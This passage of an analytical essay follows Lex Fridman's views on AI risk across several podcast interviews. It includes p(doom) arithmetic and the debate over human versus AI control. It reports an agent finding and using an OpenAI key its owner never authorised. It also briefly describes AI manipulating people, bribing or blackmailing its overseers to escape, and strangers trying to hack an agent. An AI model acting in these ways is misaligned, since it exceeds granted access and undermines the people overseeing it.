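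Fridman might have done better to argue from love, since people need their own parents and friends however capable machines become. But that reply was harder for him to make than for most people, because his plan for AI companions would bring machines into those relationships too.

### "More afraid of humans than AI systems"

Most AI safety researchers want humans to stay in control of AGI. Fridman told Yampolskiy that human control frightened him too. He said the people who control AGI would be more powerful than everyone else and would want more control, and eventually one person, "usually with a mustache or a funny hat", would start making big speeches. Yampolskiy thought the danger was even worse, because past dictators all died but advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

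Fridman found some comfort in the idea that rulers become less competent as power corrupts them, and so lose it. Yampolskiy replied that AI would help them keep it, for example through perfect surveillance. Fridman conceded that an immortal dictator was "not a great outcome". Then he said, "See, I'm more afraid of humans than AI systems." He added that he believes most humans want to do good, that all of them can do evil, and that absolute power tests them.

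These beliefs are consistent, because most people can be decent while a few do terrible things with unlimited power, and power may change people who were decent before they had it. Fridman also thinks people who do evil usually believe they are doing good. When Yampolskiy spoke of people who would torture everyone if they could, Fridman doubted that anyone in history had tried to maximize suffering. On that view, good intentions don't protect against harm, and it makes sense to trust people only where others can stop them.

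Fridman's confidence in gradual defense depends on companies and governments acting well under pressure, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that Congress's ignorance of technology was heartbreaking. He also thought companies had no reason to build an AGI they couldn't control, because they couldn't make money from it. Yampolskiy answered that each company gains from being slightly ahead of its rivals, even if the race makes everyone less safe, and that some founders want the bragging rights. Fridman agreed that human nature might override a company's interest.

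Fear of human power doesn't make AI less dangerous, either. If controlled AGI leads to tyranny and uncontrolled AGI leads to extinction, the natural conclusion is Yampolskiy's, which is not to build it. He would develop only narrow systems for particular problems, such as curing diseases. Fridman's fear does help explain why he likes openness, which spreads power. But openness also gives powerful systems to the malicious people Yampolskiy worries about, and Fridman had no way to avoid both dangers.

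### A nice voice and lonely people

Fridman was most worried about AI that works through people. He thought it would be much easier for an AI to get humans to do things for it than to take over robots. Yampolskiy agreed that social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people into doing something, would be enough to start with. Even a system that researchers had sealed off for testing could try to bribe or blackmail the people watching it.

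"We're lonely, we're flawed, we're moody," Fridman said, and he thought an AI with a nice voice could convince people to do basically anything, on an extremely large scale. In 2021 he had seen loneliness and flaws as the reasons people would bond with machines, and a robot's manipulation as part of the relationship. Now he thought the same qualities made people vulnerable. He hoped the flood of fakes might lead people to meet in person again, but Yampolskiy said that at his university online courses were growing and classroom teaching was shrinking.

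He also worried that as people rely more on AI assistants, governments or companies could come to control how they think, or their thinking could drift without anyone intending it. He called this "the slow boiling" and was more concerned about it than about extinction, at least in the near term.

De Freitas's experiments on companion apps give some support to his fear of manipulation, since emotional pressure kept people talking a little longer after they had said goodbye. But the experiments don't show that an AI could convince someone to do "basically anything", let alone help it escape. They also don't show what a companion could do to a lonely person who has confided in it for a year.

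## The 10 percent estimate of 2025 and his views since

In an interview released on June 5, 2025, Fridman gave his own p(doom) to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. They had just discussed when AGI might arrive, which Pichai thought would be slightly after 2030. Fridman expected AGI to improve itself into superintelligence fairly quickly.

Fridman then raised what he called the "ridiculous concept" of p(doom). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he put his own at "about 10%". He gave no time frame and didn't explain how he arrived at the number. He may have based it on the 1 to 20 percent range he had attributed to AI engineers a year earlier, since it falls near the middle.

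### Pichai's argument that high risk corrects itself

Pichai didn't give a number. He said he was optimistic, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The transcript of the episode's opening clip garbles this remark, so that it could mean the opposite. The full passage is clearer, and Okemwa's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* quotes him in the same sense.

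He reasoned from his experience running a company that an organization can achieve almost anything if its leader aligns everyone's incentives. Aligning all of humanity is very hard, but he thought it would eventually happen if p(doom) were high, because everyone would want to prevent the catastrophe. He therefore called the risk "self-modulating." Fridman agreed that people come together as a threat becomes more concrete, much as he had argued to Yampolskiy.

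This has happened before. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. But a few companies made most of those gases and could sell substitutes. Climate change has been much harder. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

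AI looks more like climate change, because the companies and countries involved would lose a great deal by stopping. The danger may also be harder to see, since we can measure warming as it happens, while the treacherous turn that Yampolskiy feared would come without warning. Pichai's comparison with a company doesn't help much here either, because a chief executive can set pay and dismiss people, and nobody has that kind of power over humanity.

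The argument also gets weaker as more people believe it, because someone who trusts humanity to respond in time has less reason to respond. Pichai distinguished the underlying risk from the risk that remains after people act, but Fridman didn't say which one his 10 percent referred to. If he had already counted on people coming together when he gave that number, he can't use the same hope to lower it again.

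### Doom with AI and without it

Fridman then argued that people seldom talk about the probability of doom without AI, although humans have many other ways to destroy themselves. He thought AI could well make people "smarter, kinder to each other" and more efficient. It could also ease the shortage of resources, which he considers a frequent cause of military conflict. In his view, a fair comparison would set p(doom) with AI against p(doom) without it, and AI might save civilization from its other threats. Pichai found this insightful.

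Whether the comparison favors AI depends on how large the other risks are, and Fridman gave no figure for them. In the following example, only the 10 percent is his and the other numbers are illustrative. The calculation treats the risk from AI as independent of the others.

Suppose that without AI the other risks add up to 20 percent, so humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving. With AI, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving AI itself, but it must also survive whatever remains of the other risks. For the overall chance to stay at 80 percent, the chance of surviving the other risks has to rise to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89 percent. AI therefore has to reduce those risks from 20 percent to about 11 percent, a cut of about 44 percent.

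If *q* is the total of the other risks without AI, AI has to remove a share of (1 − *q*) / (9*q*) of them to break even on survival. When *q* is 10 percent, AI has to remove all of them, and when *q* is lower, it can't break even on survival alone. If the other risks were 5 percent, for example, an AI that eliminated every one of them would still lower humanity's chance of survival from 95 percent to 90 percent.

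In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, the same as Fridman's figure. If the risks are independent, that leaves about 7 percent for everything else, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. On those numbers, Fridman's comparison counts against AI even if AI eliminates every other risk.

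Ord's numbers are rough, and they describe a world that is already developing AI, so they aren't quite the baseline Fridman needs. Fridman may also think the baseline is much higher. Later in the interview he said he would most like to know how many alien civilizations there are, living and dead. He wondered whether intelligent species need competition to develop, and whether competition leads to military conflict that "eventually kills everybody". He offered this as a possibility, and nobody has found an alien civilization to test it against. If he put the risk without AI at 50 percent, AI would need to remove only about 11 percent of it.

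The assumption of independence probably makes AI look better than it should, since AI could make other dangers worse, for instance by helping someone design a virus. Fridman's hope that AI will make people kinder also needs an explanation of how it would do so. He came closest to giving one when he talked about Beam, a Google video system that makes the other person appear in three dimensions, as if in the same room. He believes it matters a great deal that world leaders meet in person, and he wondered how much the world could have been spared if Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had met Stalin. He admitted that this sounds naive. Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938, but Britain and Germany were at war a year later.

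Besides survival, Fridman hopes for a better life. In his closing remarks he looked forward to cures for major diseases, breakthroughs in physics and energy, and knowledge that all eight billion people can use. Someone might reasonably accept slightly worse odds of survival for a much better life, but that is a different argument, and it means taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who haven't agreed to it.

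He ended the episode less confidently than his 10 percent estimate might suggest. He said he believed that humanity's positive trajectories outnumber the negative ones, "but not by much". This suggests that he sees plenty of ways for things to go badly even without doom. The remark is consistent with his estimate, because some trajectories are likelier than others and many bad futures fall short of doom.

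### The option of going slower

Fridman compared a world with AI to a world without it. But people could build AI more slowly, or build narrow systems first, as Yampolskiy wanted. The other dangers would continue in the meantime, but the harm from waiting may be small.

If the other risks total 20 percent over a century, spread evenly, and AI would remove them all on arrival, then waiting ten years carries about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe from those risks. The delay is worth it if developers use it to cut AI's own risk from 10 percent to below 8 percent. If the other risks total only 10 percent, cutting AI's risk to about 9 percent is enough. These assumptions favor Fridman's side, since no technology would end every other danger at once.

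The best reply is that a delay may not make AI any safer. If only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones will build AGI first. Researchers might also learn little about advanced systems they aren't allowed to build, and Fridman expects people to learn safety from gradually stronger systems. People whom an earlier cure would have saved will also die during the delay.

But the first part of this reply is hard to combine with Pichai's argument. If humanity can't agree to slow down, there is less reason to expect it to unite when the risk becomes high.

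### Jobs, robots and the "doomer take" in January 2026

Fridman returned to these questions on January 31, 2026, in an episode with the machine learning researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he discussed *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI first automates programming completely and then AI research. He said *AI 2027* had moved its prediction to 2031, and that his own was "probably even beyond 2031". He seems to have meant full automation of programming, which he found easier to think about than AGI. He also said language models had not yet produced an obvious leap in the economy.

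He was cautious about robots. A chatbot can fail in interesting ways without much harm, he said, but a robot in people's homes is "almost allowed to fail never", over billions of interactions. He thought people in robotics hardly talk about this. In 2021 he had wanted home companions with flaws, because flaws help people bond. The two views are compatible, since a clumsy robot may be endearing if its mistakes are harmless, but an engineer would have to choose the flaws carefully.

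He spoke most strongly about jobs. He said people can argue that new jobs will appear and the economy will grow, but each lost job is still "a real personal tragedy" for someone. He hoped the flood of poor AI-generated content would make people place more value on being together in person.

The danger to civilization came up only in the last few minutes. Fridman said that even "relatively dumb AI applied at scale" could destabilize civilization, and superintelligent systems more so. He said the "doomer take" was important to consider "a little bit" and asked his guests whether people would be okay. Lambert thought they would, because humans tend to find a way. Raschka wasn't worried about a takeover, since he sees AI as a tool that people direct.

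Fridman didn't challenge either answer. He said he was excited that AI holds up a mirror to people and might help explain consciousness. Then he joked that humans would win a war against the machines, probably with the help of open-source language models, and apologized for being ridiculous. He didn't estimate the risk, so it isn't clear whether he still would have said 10 percent.

### An agent with access to everything

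Two weeks later, on February 12, he released an interview with Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can use any files and accounts the user gives it access to. In his introduction, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Fridman described the public reaction as a mix of "clickbait fearmongering" and fully justifiable concern. He called such an agent a "security minefield" but also the future.

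He said that OpenClaw represents freedom, and that "with freedom comes responsibility." Users control their own data, as he had wanted for his AI companions, so they also have to protect it. This is a lot to ask of ordinary users, and a mistake can hurt other people, because a hijacked agent can write to everyone its owner knows. Even Steinberger put an early version in a public chat group before he built any proper isolation for it. He simply instructed it to listen only to him while strangers tried to hack it.

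Steinberger also described the moment that convinced him, when he sent the agent a voice message although he had never built support for audio. The agent worked out the file format, converted the file, found an OpenAI key on his computer and used it to get a transcript. Fridman was impressed that it did this without being taught.

In 2024 Fridman had doubted that existing methods would lead to AI that decides for itself and deceives people. Steinberger's agent decided by itself to use a key he hadn't told it to use, though it was trying to help and didn't deceive him. Such initiative makes agents both useful and hard to control.

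### Huang's claim about AGI and Fridman's view of love

On March 23 Fridman released an interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposed testing for AGI by whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether such an AI was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

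That was Huang's claim, and Fridman didn't endorse it. He asked whether an AI could run such a company, and Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last. Huang said an agent might create an app that billions of people pay 50 cents for and then forget, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang was describing a lucky hit, which is much less than matching human experts in most fields.

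Fridman again brought up people who lose their jobs. Huang had argued that the number of radiologists grew after AI surpassed humans at reading scans, because hospitals could treat more patients. Fridman hoped for similar results elsewhere, but still expected "a lot of pain" and said he didn't know what to do about it. He also recommended that people worried about their work use chatbots as a "great life coach" that can give them a plan.

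When Huang said his chips would never feel nervous, Fridman talked about people falling deeply in love, having their hearts broken and fearing death. He found it very hard to imagine a computational device experiencing that, but said AI had surprised him a lot recently and he was open to more surprises. In 2021 he had thought that machines living closely with people would need some properties of consciousness. Now he described AI as an "incredible tool" that makes humans more powerful, and said it would help people "celebrate humans more".

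This sounds quite different from his older idea of a family member that can say no to its owner, but he didn't say he had given up that idea, and he was agreeing with a guest who had just insisted that humanity matters more than intelligence. He is also openly a fan of Huang's, and in October the Lex Fridman Podcast channel released a film of the two visiting Taiwan, so his conversations with Huang are a poor place to look for hard questions about AI.

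### Code that nobody reads

By August 26, when he released an interview with the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), Fridman thought AI had taken over programming "faster than anything else in human history." In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, he dated the change to around the end of 2025, when AI went from writing perhaps a fifth of many great developers' code to 80 percent.

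Fridman's January forecast had been too cautious in some respects. Lambert had expected AI to add features to programs like Slack within the year, but Fridman had doubted it, saying that moving Chrome's tabs to the left side was "not a next year thing". DHH now reported that agents had written all the new code in the latest version of his Linux operating system. But he had found large existing products surprisingly hard to speed up, and Fridman noted that programs such as Photoshop didn't seem to be improving any faster. DHH blamed this mainly on how big companies work.

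DHH said that he felt no existential threat from AI and understood the threat only as an intellectual idea. Fridman said that for a simple web application, a good programmer can trust AI enough to skip reading the code and judge it by how the program behaves. Where a failure could kill people, as in self-driving cars or nuclear plants, he thought that programmers should "maybe" read the code more carefully.

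It makes sense to check more when more is at stake, but "maybe" is a weak word for a nuclear plant. The NASA cockpit studies also give a reason to worry that a programmer who hasn't needed to read code for a year won't read it well when it matters.

The speed he described is also a problem for the hope he shared with Pichai. If AI can transform a profession in months, people may have little time to notice a danger and organize against it.
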